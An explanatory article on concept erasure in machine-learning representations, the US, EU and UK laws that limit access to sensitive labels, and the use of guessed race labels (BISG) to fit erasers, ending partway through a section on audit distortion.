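# Keeping Information Out of a Model Without Labels for It

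## What it means for a model not to know something

Concept erasure is a family of machine-learning techniques for removing one kind of information, such as a person's gender or race, from the numbers a model computes with, while keeping those numbers otherwise useful. Developers use it to stop a model from relying on gender in a hiring decision, or to share medical data without revealing anything beyond the diagnosis. Most of the techniques start from examples labeled with the unwanted information, such as CVs marked with the applicant's gender. When the law or practical obstacles make these labels unavailable, developers need a substitute, and they can't judge one without knowing how the labels were used.

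Suppose a company trains a model to screen CVs for management jobs and deletes the gender field before training. The model can still infer gender from wording, because job titles, hobbies and turns of phrase differ between men and women on average. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) point out in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* that if few of the managers' CVs in the training data come from women, a classifier may learn to favour men even though it was never given anyone's gender. Deleting more text helps only up to a point. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) describes removing names, email addresses and links, then words such as "waitress", then hobbies, then whichever remaining terms best predict gender. Taken to its end, this procedure leaves a handful of job-specific keywords and removes most of what a recruiter wanted to read.

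A language model turns each CV into a list of numbers, the *representation* (X), and computes its output from that list. Erasure works on this representation. The company wants the output to match a *task label* (Y), here whether the applicant suits a management post, but wants X to reveal nothing about the *guarded attribute* (Z), here gender. To test this, a researcher trains a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts Z from X, and compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the larger group.

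Ordinary representations do badly on this test. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, probed representations of short professional biographies from BERT, an early language model, and recovered the subject's gender 99.4% of the time, compared with 53.5% for guessing. A probe can recover an attribute even when the network was trained on an unrelated task. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets, using data with equal numbers of each race in each sentiment class, and a probe still recovered the author's race (inferred from dialect) 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

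*Erasure* means changing the representation so that nobody can predict the guarded attribute from it. *Leakage* is whatever information about the attribute remains afterwards.

### Inputs, outcomes and representations

People often confuse three goals that concern different parts of the system. The first is to leave gender out of the inputs, and the CV example shows why this achieves little. The second is to make outcomes equal. One common measure of this, demographic parity, compares how often the model selects men and women. Another compares error rates, such as the share of female surgeons and of male surgeons that the model recognises as surgeons. The third is erasure, which removes gender from the model's internal representation, between the inputs and the outputs.

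The goals are loosely connected. If X carries no information about Z, then any model that computes its output from X alone selects both groups at the same rate. The reverse does not hold, because a company can equalise selection rates by setting different cut-offs for women and men, which requires knowing each person's gender. Erasure does not equalise error rates either. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) edited BERT's representations of biographies until no linear probe could predict gender from them. A classifier that predicted profession kept most of its accuracy (77.3%, down from 79.3%), and the typical gap between women and men in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the same edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158.

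### Two standards of erasure

The strict standard is zero mutual information between the representation and the attribute:

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X) = 0

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z, in bits, and H(Z | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing X. Erasure is perfect when the two are equal, because seeing X then doesn't help in guessing Z, and no probe can succeed. But nobody can reliably estimate mutual information from a limited sample of representations that are hundreds of numbers long.

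Researchers therefore usually settle for a standard that names its opponent. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call an attribute guarded with respect to a class of classifiers if none of them can beat guessing the majority. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) restates the idea with a tolerance: the information that predictors of the chosen family can extract must stay below some small amount. The family that matters most in practice is the linear one, which multiplies each number in X by a weight and adds up the results. Belrose and colleagues define *linear guardedness* as the state in which no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function (the class that includes the usual training losses). They proved that this holds exactly when

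Cov(X, Z) = 0

that is, when every number in the representation has zero covariance with the attribute. This in turn is the same as saying that the average representation is identical in every group.

The useful direction follows from Jensen's inequality. A linear predictor's expected loss on real CVs is at least as high as its expected loss after replacing each woman's CV with the average woman's and each man's with the average man's. If those two averages are equal, the replaced CVs are all the same, so the predictor can do no better than one that ignores them. Ruling out all of the infinitely many linear probes therefore only requires comparing the group averages, which anyone with labelled examples can compute in one pass.

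### How erasure works when labels exist

The equivalence also gives a method for removing the information, which is to compute the covariance of X with Z from labelled examples, find the direction in which it points, and remove that direction from every representation.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which does nearly this and no more. SAL computes the covariance between each number in X and each component of Z, uses singular value decomposition to rank directions by how strongly they vary with Z, and projects the top k directions out of the data. The user picks k by setting a threshold on how fast the covariance falls off from one direction to the next.

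LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from Belrose and colleagues, meets the same condition with the smallest possible edit. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average representation. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the part that covaries with Z, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x. The rescaling matters because the numbers in a representation correlate with one another, and a cut that ignores the correlations takes other information with it. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B model and measured how well it still predicted text. Its error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. They put the difference between the two methods down to SAL's collateral damage.

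Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, trains a linear classifier to predict Z, projects the data so that this classifier can no longer predict it, trains another on the projected data, and repeats. This can remove many dimensions. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from BERT, twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of 768 dimensions and a classifier could still do better than guessing, whereas LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

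A small example shows both what these methods achieve and where they stop. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, and there are four CVs:

| CV | Gender | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | woman | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| B | woman | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| C | man | (0, −2) | (1, −1) |
| D | man | (−2, 0) | (−1, 1) |

Before erasure, a linear probe has an easy job: the two numbers add up to 2 for each woman and −2 for each man. The women's average is (1, 1) and the men's is (−1, −1). With Z = 1 for women and 0 for men, the covariance of X with Z is (0.5, 0.5), which points along the diagonal. To project that direction out, subtract (1, 1) from each woman and add (1, 1) to each man. Both averages are now (0, 0), the covariance is zero, and a logistic regression fitted to the four points gives every CV the same fifty-fifty answer. (SAL and LEACE make the same cut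 here, because a point's position along the diagonal happens to have zero covariance with its position across it.)

Gender can still be recovered, however, because the women now lie further from the centre than the men. The rule "the first number is above 1.5 or below −1.5" picks out both women and neither man. The guarantee covers expected loss, not accuracy, so even a single straight cut at 1.5, placed by hand, sorts three of the four correctly. The same happens with real data. Shao and colleagues used SAL to remove two directions from word vectors, which cut a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 50.2%, but SAL does not protect against nonlinear classifiers.

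### Nonlinear erasure and its price

Adversarial training, which predates SAL and LEACE, targets nonlinear probes directly. The developer trains three networks together: an encoder that produces X, a classifier that predicts Y from X, and an adversary that predicts the attribute Z from X. At each step, the adversary's gradient updates the adversary to predict Z better, and the same gradient with its sign reversed updates the encoder to make Z harder to predict. When the adversary's accuracy drops to chance, Z appears to be gone from X.

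Elazar and Goldberg tested whether information is gone from an encoder once the adversary it was trained against can no longer recover it. When they trained an encoder to predict sentiment while hiding race, the adversary finished at 49.0% accuracy, slightly below chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a fresh probe with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets the encoder had never processed. On a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, the fresh probe recovered race 63.1% of the time. Larger adversaries, heavier weights on the adversary's loss and several adversaries at once reduced the leakage somewhat but did not eliminate it. A likely reason is that the encoder kept changing while the adversary trained, whereas the fresh probe trained on a frozen encoder. These networks were small by current standards, but a training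 adversary's failure is still weak evidence of erasure, and testing for erasure still requires a new probe.

Later nonlinear methods had the same weakness. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested several of them with a range of nonlinear probes on three datasets. After the best earlier method was applied, probes still predicted the attribute with accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance on representations from a fine-tuned BERT, and 8 to 12 points above on those from a frozen one. The paper's own method, Obliviator, reduced accuracy to chance. It minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which resembles covariance but covers a very large family of smooth nonlinear functions of X and Z. With a suitable choice of that family, HSIC is zero only if X and Z are independent. Obliviator lowers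 HSIC in stages because one large step tends to destroy useful information along with the attribute.

Some loss is unavoidable whatever the method. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that after perfect erasure, the new representation can share at most H(X | Z) bits with the old one, where H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about the old representation X that remains once the concept Z is known. Suppose women's CVs come in forms x₁ and x₂ and men's in forms x₃ and x₄, all equally likely. Identifying one of the four takes two bits, and one of those bits is gender. An eraser that maps x₁ and x₃ to one output, and x₂ and x₄ to another, keeps the other bit in full. This works because the two groups have the same distribution once the forms are renamed. If women's CVs split 90–10 between their forms and men's split 50–50, perfect erasure is still possible, but the eraser has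 to assign some outputs at random and keeps less information than the limit allows. The derivation assumes a finite set of possible representations with no overlap between the groups. For real embeddings, the distributions have to be estimated, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are.

A different conflict arises when the task label and the attribute are associated, as they are in most cases that people worry about. Suppose 80% of the men's CVs and 20% of the women's carry the management label. A linear score that is one point higher for management CVs would average 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women, but linear guardedness requires equal averages. The simplest way to equalise them is to raise women's scores by 0.6 points relative to men's at each value of the label, but then anyone who knows the label can infer gender from the score. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved the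 general result in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. When the task label and the attribute are associated, a representation that keeps a linear signal for the task cannot be linearly guarded both across the whole population and within each task group.

They saw the effect in hospital chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the guarded attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. After LEACE, chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attack on the whole population did worse than guessing from the diagnosis. To fix this, He and colleagues use a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis. This version gives up guardedness across the population, and a hospital needs both labels for every image to fit it. Whether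 that is a good trade depends on whether recipients of the data may know the diagnosis anyway.

The strongest results with full labels come from a conditional autoencoder introduced in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026). An encoder turns X into a new representation, and a decoder tries to rebuild X from that representation and the true value of the attribute Z. Since the decoder receives Z directly, the new representation doesn't have to contain it. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between the new representation and Z, with a single weight to balance the two. If reconstruction is perfect and the new representation is fully independent of Z, it keeps everything about X except the attribute, and no probe can recover Z from it.

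Training does not guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the attribute, which cannot be quite true of biographies because some professions are mostly female. When Simai and colleagues gradually broke this assumption in a simulation, the attribute stayed hidden throughout, but some of the content entangled with it was lost. On BERT biographies, their method reduced gender accuracy to about 56%, close to guessing, and kept profession accuracy at about 74%. At a similar level of erasure, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 61% with profession labels and 56% without them. Simai and colleagues call their method "unsupervised", which in this literature means that it uses no task labels, though every training example still needs its value of Z.

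### The three jobs that labels do

Labels for the guarded attribute have three separate uses, the most obvious of which is training. SAL and LEACE need them to compute a covariance, INLP needs them to fit its classifiers, and the autoencoder needs them for its decoder and its penalty. Once the eraser is trained, the company can run it on a new applicant's CV without knowing the applicant's gender. Training may also take fewer labels than one would expect, since Shao and colleagues found that a relatively small labelled sample was enough for SAL.

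People also use labels to choose a method's settings, such as how many directions SAL drops, how many rounds INLP runs and how much weight the autoencoder gives to independence over reconstruction. Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method, LEOPARD, projects the data onto a smaller space whose size the user sets. One way they suggest to choose the size is to measure a probe's accuracy on validation data, which requires labels, and take the largest size at which that accuracy stays below a chosen threshold.

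The last step is to check the result, which requires labels that the eraser has not used. An optimal linear probe scores at chance by construction on the data used to fit LEACE, so that score is no evidence about new data. Therefore, He and colleagues fitted the eraser on one group of patients, trained the attacking probes on a second and scored them on a third. Measuring the gap in outcomes between women and men also requires labels, even if the developer never looks inside the model.

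A substitute for labels may do only one of these jobs. For example, a company that trains its eraser on guesses about people's gender still has to find out whether the erasure worked for actual women and men. The jobs are also separate when the goal is to keep out a body of knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, and the labels mark which training texts contain it.

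## Laws and secrecy rules that keep the labels out of reach

Erasure requires labels, which come from people who state their race or religion, or from experts who can recognise dangerous material. The law often restricts both sources, but unevenly. For example, a US bank must ask mortgage applicants their race but may not ask credit card applicants theirs.

### Lending in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements the act through Regulation B. One of the regulation's rules, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. A loan officer who doesn't know an applicant's race will find it harder to discriminate by race. But a statistical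 model can infer race from other data, as with gender in CVs, and the ban leaves the lender without the labels it would need to detect this.

Lenders must, however, request this information for loans secured on the applicant's home, so that regulators can monitor mortgage lending. Some must also collect it from small business owners. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*, a law firm's summary, reports that a rule of May 2026 raised the threshold for this duty from 100 loans a year to 1,000. The CFPB set the compliance date at 1 January 2028.

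For most other loans, the main way to get labels is a self-test. A lender may ask applicants their race to check its own compliance with the act, if it tells them why it is asking, that they need not answer, and that it may not discriminate based on the answer. CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* encourages this by keeping the results from agencies and plaintiffs in cases under the act, provided the lender corrects any likely violation. This protection covers only tests that create new facts, such as sending fictitious applicants to a branch, and not statistical analysis of existing loan files.

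Until July 2026, lenders also had a strong reason to make this effort. Under Regulation B's "effects test", a practice that looked neutral but disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not meet as well by less unequal means. Cautious banks therefore measured their disparities and looked for alternatives. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April 2026 and effective on 21 July, deleted the test. Under the new text, neutral criteria break the law only if somebody designs or applies them as proxies, intending to favour or disfavour a protected group.

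The CFPB argues that the act, unlike the employment and housing statutes, has no language about the effects of a lender's conduct. It also fears that liability for effects pushes lenders to consider race to even out their results. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change, and several commenters objected that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. This objection applies to the models that erasure is meant for, since a credit model can come to encode race without anyone intending it, because race helped to predict defaults in past data. The effects test could cover such a model, but the act as the CFPB reads it does not.

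Lenders now have less incentive to measure unequal effects. The CFPB expects them to save money that they spend on creating, testing and auditing models for such effects. Consumer advocates replied that this testing also helps lenders find new customers, and the bureau answered that lenders will keep looking for profitable opportunities anyway. That is plausible for creditworthy people whom a model wrongly rejects, but the search for profit gives a lender no reason to look for a criterion that is both profitable and unequal in its effects. Measuring may even become a legal risk, because if a lender finds a disparity and keeps the model, a plaintiff could offer the record of that finding as evidence of intent. Some commenters asked whether lenders could keep estimating applicants' race to check their compliance. The bureau declined to say, because it considered such guidance too detailed for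 a regulation.

The rule also doesn't settle how the law treats erasure. A lender that uses race labels to fit an eraser is using race to change its model, which resembles what the CFPB objects to. But the lender does so to keep race out of individual decisions.

The exception for self-tests may also have narrowed. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for consumer lawyers from the National Consumer Law Center, notes that the provisions on what a lender may ask are unchanged. But those provisions allow questions about race only in a test of compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If the act does not cover unequal effects, a survey designed to measure them arguably does not test compliance with it. A lender could respond that the survey still does, because a large disparity may be a sign of intentional discrimination, which is still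 illegal.

Other laws still cover unequal effects. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act does, and the Act applies to home-equity and home-improvement loans. In January 2026 the housing department, HUD, proposed removing its regulation on the subject, but that would not undo the Court's reading of the statute. For other kinds of credit, state law matters most. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a statute against credit discrimination, and some of these statutes cover unequal effects. New York's financial regulator wrote to remind lenders that the state's law may do so. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court to vacate the CFPB's rule.

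| Type of loan | May the lender ask race and sex? | Law on unequal effects, on the CFPB's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage or home-equity loan | Must ask, in most cases | Fair Housing Act and some state laws |
| Small-business loan | Must ask if it makes enough such loans, from 2028 | Some state laws |
| Credit card or personal loan | Only in a self-test | Some state laws |

Federal liability for unequal effects thus remains mainly where lenders already hold the labels. For credit cards, the only legal reason left to measure those effects is state law. But the federal privilege for self-tests does not apply in a suit brought solely under a state statute, so a court could order the lender to disclose what it found. Because the ban covers asking applicants their race, lenders have long estimated it from surnames and addresses instead.

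### Sensitive data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits any use of "special categories" of personal data, in every sector, unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A company that wants to erase gender from CVs can therefore use gender labels on an ordinary legal basis, but it would need an exception to use ethnicity labels. Employers can rarely rely on the exception for explicit consent, because consent counts only if people are free to refuse.

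Guessing the attribute may not avoid the prohibition. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data revealing a sensitive fact only indirectly can still be special-category data. A company that infers ethnicity from surnames is therefore probably processing special-category data.

Article 4a of the AI Act, added by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and in force since 27 July 2026, creates an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems use special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many used for hiring and credit scoring. Providers must pseudonymise the data, control and document access to it, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act,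 gives the article's full text.

Providers must also be unable to find and correct the bias effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", and must record why. Article 4a therefore lets a provider use people's real ethnicity only if synthetic records would not have been enough. A provider that relied on synthetic records that missed the bias may struggle to show that it examined its system properly, as the act requires for high-risk systems. The article doesn't specify how well a substitute must work to count as effective, so an experiment measuring how much leakage a substitute leaves could help to decide whether a company may lawfully hold the real labels.

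The natural way to show that synthetic data misses a bias is to compare it with real labels, but the provider may not use those until it has shown that it needs them. Published comparisons on other datasets can help to the extent that those datasets resemble the provider's own. A provider might also be able to train an eraser without real labels but still need some to check it. Article 4a covers detecting bias as well as correcting it, so on a plain reading the provider could then process a labelled test set without using real labels in training.

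The safeguards also make the model harder to check. If the provider deletes the labels after correcting the bias, it has none left to test the next version of the model. The ban on access by other parties also appears to exclude outside auditors.

Article 4a replaces an exception that covered only providers of high-risk systems. It also covers organisations that deploy those systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. These newly covered organisations must meet the same conditions, and the possible bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The argument for the extension is that bias depends on whom a system is used on. A vendor may find no disparity in its own test data when a bank that runs the model on its customers would find one, and the old exception did not let the bank check for it.

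The EU's data protection authorities were more cautious. In a joint opinion on the draft in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor accepted the extension in principle but worried about abuse. That worry is reasonable, because almost any developer can claim to be looking for bias. They wanted to keep the standard of strict necessity and limit the permission to cases where the potential harm is serious enough. The adopted text does require strict necessity throughout, but "a negative impact on fundamental rights" could describe a great many systems, so the permission's breadth depends largely on how strictly regulators read that phrase.

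The extension doesn't require anyone to look for bias or to disclose their ethnicity. A company that never collected the labels still has to find people willing to provide them.

### Images that testers may not create

The law restricts the labels for race and religion, but for child sexual abuse material it restricts the examples themselves. In the UK it is a crime to make or possess an indecent photograph of a child, or a computer-made image that looks like one. A tester who checks whether an image model will produce such an image therefore risks committing the offence if it does. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the government telling the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations face "significant legal jeopardy from testing". A developer in this position cannot collect its own labelled examples for a filter or directly measure how often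 the filter fails.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, extends the criminal law from images to tools. It makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply anything made or adapted for creating such images, including software. People acting to prevent or investigate crime have a defence, as do the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the online safety regulator. This defence is an uncomfortable one to rely on for routine safety checks, because a company that tests its own model before release would have to prove that it was acting to prevent crime.

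The act therefore includes a separate technology testing defence. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, it lets the Secretary of State permit relevant organisations to possess these generators for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what a model can do. The government told the Lords that the defence would also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent.

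Royal Assent alone did not give testers this protection, because the Secretary of State must first use the power. The new generator offences did not take effect at Royal Assent either, and in August 2026 the official text still marked them as "prospective", or not yet in force. The older offences of making and possessing images do apply, so a tester without permission under the new defence still risks prosecution.

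EU law has made testing more important. The amended AI Act bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, except where national law provides a defence. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if they can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material without significant modification and lack reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent it. Developers therefore need evidence that their safeguards are reliable, but the most direct way to get it is to try to make the safeguards fail, which may be a crime. Some researchers test image models on lawful stand-ins instead.

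### Weapons information that is itself secret

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies no matter who produced the information, so it can cover work by a private company that never had access to a government document.

A developer who wants to keep knowledge of nuclear weapons out of a model needs someone to label the texts that contain it. Many public descriptions of these weapons exist, some accurate and some not, and the people who can reliably tell them apart hold security clearances. If one of them labeled a public text as accurate, the label itself could disclose classified information.

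Secrecy rules also make it harder to test a model for dangerous information. An expert with a security clearance can question the model and recognise a dangerous answer, but may not be allowed to tell the developer what made it dangerous. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration worked around this for one classifier by using synthetic prompts. Most information about hazardous biology and chemistry is not classified, so the obstacles in those fields are more often the cost of expert time and the risk of collecting the most dangerous material in one place.

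### Refusals, gaps and disputed categories

Developers also lack labels for reasons largely unrelated to secrecy or recent legislation. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people working on machine-learning products and surveyed another 267. Many teams had no demographic data on individual users, and some wanted tools that could work with coarser information, such as the make-up of a neighbourhood. In *Awareness in Practice* (2020), Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed compared credit, employment and health care in the United States and found no consistent approach to collecting demographic data. Large employers reported the race and sex of their staff to the government. Most lenders outside the mortgage market could not ask for such data, and health insurers could ask but often had incomplete records.

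Even when an organisation asks for labels, some people will decline to give them, and they may differ from those who answer. Suppose that 30% of women and 30% of men leave the gender question blank on a job application. The company fits an eraser to the applicants who answered, and some number in the representation now averages 0 for both the women and the men in that group. If the same number averages 0.4 for the women who declined and −0.4 for the men who declined, the averages for all women and all men are 0.12 and −0.12. Linear guardedness then fails for the whole pool, and a test on the people who answered cannot reveal the failure.

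Records filled in by someone else have a different weakness, because a clerk who judges race by appearance may not choose the category the person would have chosen. The categories also change. In 2024 the US government merged its separate questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity and added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, whom the earlier standard had counted as white. An eraser fitted to the older records equalises the average for white people as a whole, but it may leave people of Middle Eastern or North African descent easy to identify, and a check that uses the old categories will not show the leak.

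## Training against a guessed label

A lender that is not allowed to ask applicants their race can still guess it from their names and addresses, because both are correlated with race in the United States. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed in the late 2000s to study unequal care. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adopted it to look for discrimination in car loans and other non-mortgage credit. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) reports that surname and address together give a more accurate guess than either alone.

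A developer can use such a guess, the *proxy label* (W), in place of the guarded attribute (Z) in any method that needs Z. Whether the method then removes Z depends more on which people the guess is wrong about than on how often it is wrong.

### From a name and an address to a probability

BISG starts with the racial make-up of everyone who shares the person's surname and adjusts it for where the person lives:

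P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r)

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to racial group r, and the census publishes this figure. P(g | r) is the share of all members of group r who live in area g. Multiplying the two for each group, then dividing each product by the sum of the products, gives probabilities that add up to one.

Take an invented applicant, Dana Harris, with invented figures:

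| Group | Share of people named Harris | Members of the group who live in her area, per 100,000 | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.42 | 6 | 2.52 | 80% |
| White | 0.52 | 1 | 0.52 | 16% |
| Other | 0.06 | 2 | 0.12 | 4% |

Based on her surname alone, the best guess is that she is white. But Black people are six times as likely as white people to live in her area, which multiplies the odds that she is Black rather than white by six and reverses the guess. A later version, BIFSG, also multiplies by the share of each group that has the person's first name. If Dana were twice as common a name among white people as in the other groups, the probability that she is Black would fall to 68%. The figures for names often come from voter files, because some southern states ask voters their race when they register. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman,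 Olivella and Imai, 2023) provides tables from six such states that cover 338,000 surnames and 136,000 first names.

The multiplication is valid only if surname and address are independent within each racial group. This assumption fails because relatives often share a surname and live near each other. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a correction by Greengard and Gelman, who use voter files to count how often each surname occurs in each place.

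Researchers also disagree about how to use the probabilities. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* (2023) adds them up over all claimants to estimate the group's make-up, and notes that BISG is not designed to assign a race to an individual record. *Trends in medical debt in the United States* (2026) assigns each borrower to the most likely group, so Dana Harris would count as Black. It cites a concordance statistic of 0.93 for Black borrowers, which means that a random Black borrower gets a higher probability of being Black than a random borrower of another race 93% of the time. The probabilities therefore rank borrowers well, but the statistic doesn't measure how many people get the wrong label.

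Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, used BIFSG to label 1.85 million North Carolina voters with their most likely racial group. They then compared the labels with the race each voter had reported. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% were Black. But only 65% of Black voters were labelled Black, and most of the rest were labelled white. Among voters who were not Black, 7% were labelled Black.

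### When a guess gives the right direction

LEACE, the linear eraser described earlier, needs labels only to compute the covariance of the representation X with Z. He et al. note that for an attribute with two values, LEACE rescales the data and then removes at most one direction. So a developer who fits LEACE to guesses W gets the right eraser if Cov(X, W) points in the same direction as Cov(X, Z).

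Let Z be 1 for Black applicants and 0 for everyone else, and let W be 1 for applicants labelled Black. The proxy's true positive rate t is the share of Black applicants who get the label, and its false positive rate f is the share of other applicants who get it. Any covariance splits into a part between groups and a part within them:

Cov(X, W) = Cov(E[X | Z], E[W | Z]) + E[Cov(X, W | Z)]

The average of W is t among Black applicants and f among the others, so E[W | Z] = f + (t − f)Z. The constant f doesn't affect the covariance, and the first term becomes (t − f) times the covariance of X with Z:

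Cov(X, W) = (t − f) Cov(X, Z) + E[Cov(X, W | Z)]

The last term measures how much X and the guess vary together among people of the same race. It is zero if the proxy's errors are random within each group, so that the Black applicants it misses have the same representations, on average, as those it finds, and likewise for everyone else. Cov(X, W) then points in the same direction as Cov(X, Z) but is shorter. The vector's length doesn't affect which direction LEACE removes, so with enough data LEACE produces the same eraser as it would with true labels.

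The proxy can therefore be quite weak. For Black voters in North Carolina, t − f is about 0.58. A value of 0.1 would also work, but the signal would be a tenth as strong as with true labels, with the same sampling noise, so the developer would need roughly a hundred times as many people for the same precision.

Nonlinear erasure also works with a guessed label if the label's errors are random, which here means that the label is independent of X within each true group. The people labelled Black and the people not labelled Black are both mixtures of the two true groups, in different proportions. If the edited representation has the same distribution in both mixtures, it must have the same distribution in both true groups, because otherwise the mixture with more Black people would have a different distribution from the other.

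The argument covers fitting an eraser to guesses but not applying one with them. The *LEACE* paper also derives an "oracle" version for cases where the attribute is known for every person:

X′ = X − Cov(X, Z) Var(Z)⁻¹ (Z − E[Z])

This moves each person by the average difference for their group, which is a smaller edit than ordinary LEACE makes. If the developer uses W instead of Z, everyone with a wrong label moves the wrong way. With random errors, 1 − ρ² of the covariance remains, where ρ is the correlation between W and Z. For two groups of equal size, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, ρ is 0.6 and 64% remains. Ordinary LEACE, fitted to the same guesses, would remove all of the covariance.

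### Errors that follow the neighbourhood

BISG's errors are unlikely to be random, because it uses a person's address to guess their race. It is more likely to label a white applicant Black in a mostly Black neighbourhood than elsewhere. A representation of a credit application probably also reflects the neighbourhood, through income, rent or local default rates. X and W then vary together among people of the same race, so the last term of the identity is no longer zero.

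An illustration with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the representation has two features, scaled so that each has variance 1 and they are uncorrelated. The first differs between Black and other applicants, with Cov(X, Z) = (0.20, 0). The second records how urban the address is, which in this example has no covariance with race but does vary with the proxy's errors. If t − f = 0.6 and the within-group term is (0, 0.09), then

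Cov(X, W) = 0.6 × (0.20, 0) + (0, 0.09) = (0.12, 0.09)

Dividing this vector by its length, 0.15, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6), which LEACE removes when it should have removed (1, 0). The component of Cov(X, Z) along the removed direction is 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16. Subtracting 0.16 × (0.8, 0.6) from (0.20, 0) leaves (0.072, −0.096), which has length 0.12, so 60% of the covariance with race remains.

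The edit gives the second feature a covariance with race that it didn't have before. A check against the guesses would miss this, because the covariance with W is now exactly zero and no linear probe can predict W better than a constant guess. More data doesn't help, since it only makes the estimate of the wrong direction more precise. The damage depends on how large the part of the within-group term perpendicular to the signal (0.09) is compared with the signal (0.12). If the within-group term had pointed along the first feature, the errors in the guesses would have done no harm.

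The rounded label works if name and address don't matter to X once race is fixed. Keeping the BISG probability, without rounding it, replaces this assumption with the assumption that X has no covariance with race, on average, among people with the same surname and area. If that holds and the probabilities are accurate, their covariance with X equals Cov(X, Z). Neither assumption is quite true for a credit file.

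*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race Is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker assumption, that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, location and other recorded facts. In a test on North Carolina voters, its method cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. An eraser could use the same method, because LEACE only needs the average of each feature in each group, and the method can estimate those averages by treating each feature as the outcome. But the assumption would then have to hold for every feature. That is harder to defend for hundreds of numbers that a language model computes from a document with the applicant's name on it than for party registration.

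### How large the distortion was in one audit

The within-group term can be large in practice. Xin and colleagues effectively measured it for car insurance. Regulators relied on guessed race in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether guesses could justify the penalties. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are now considering similar tests.

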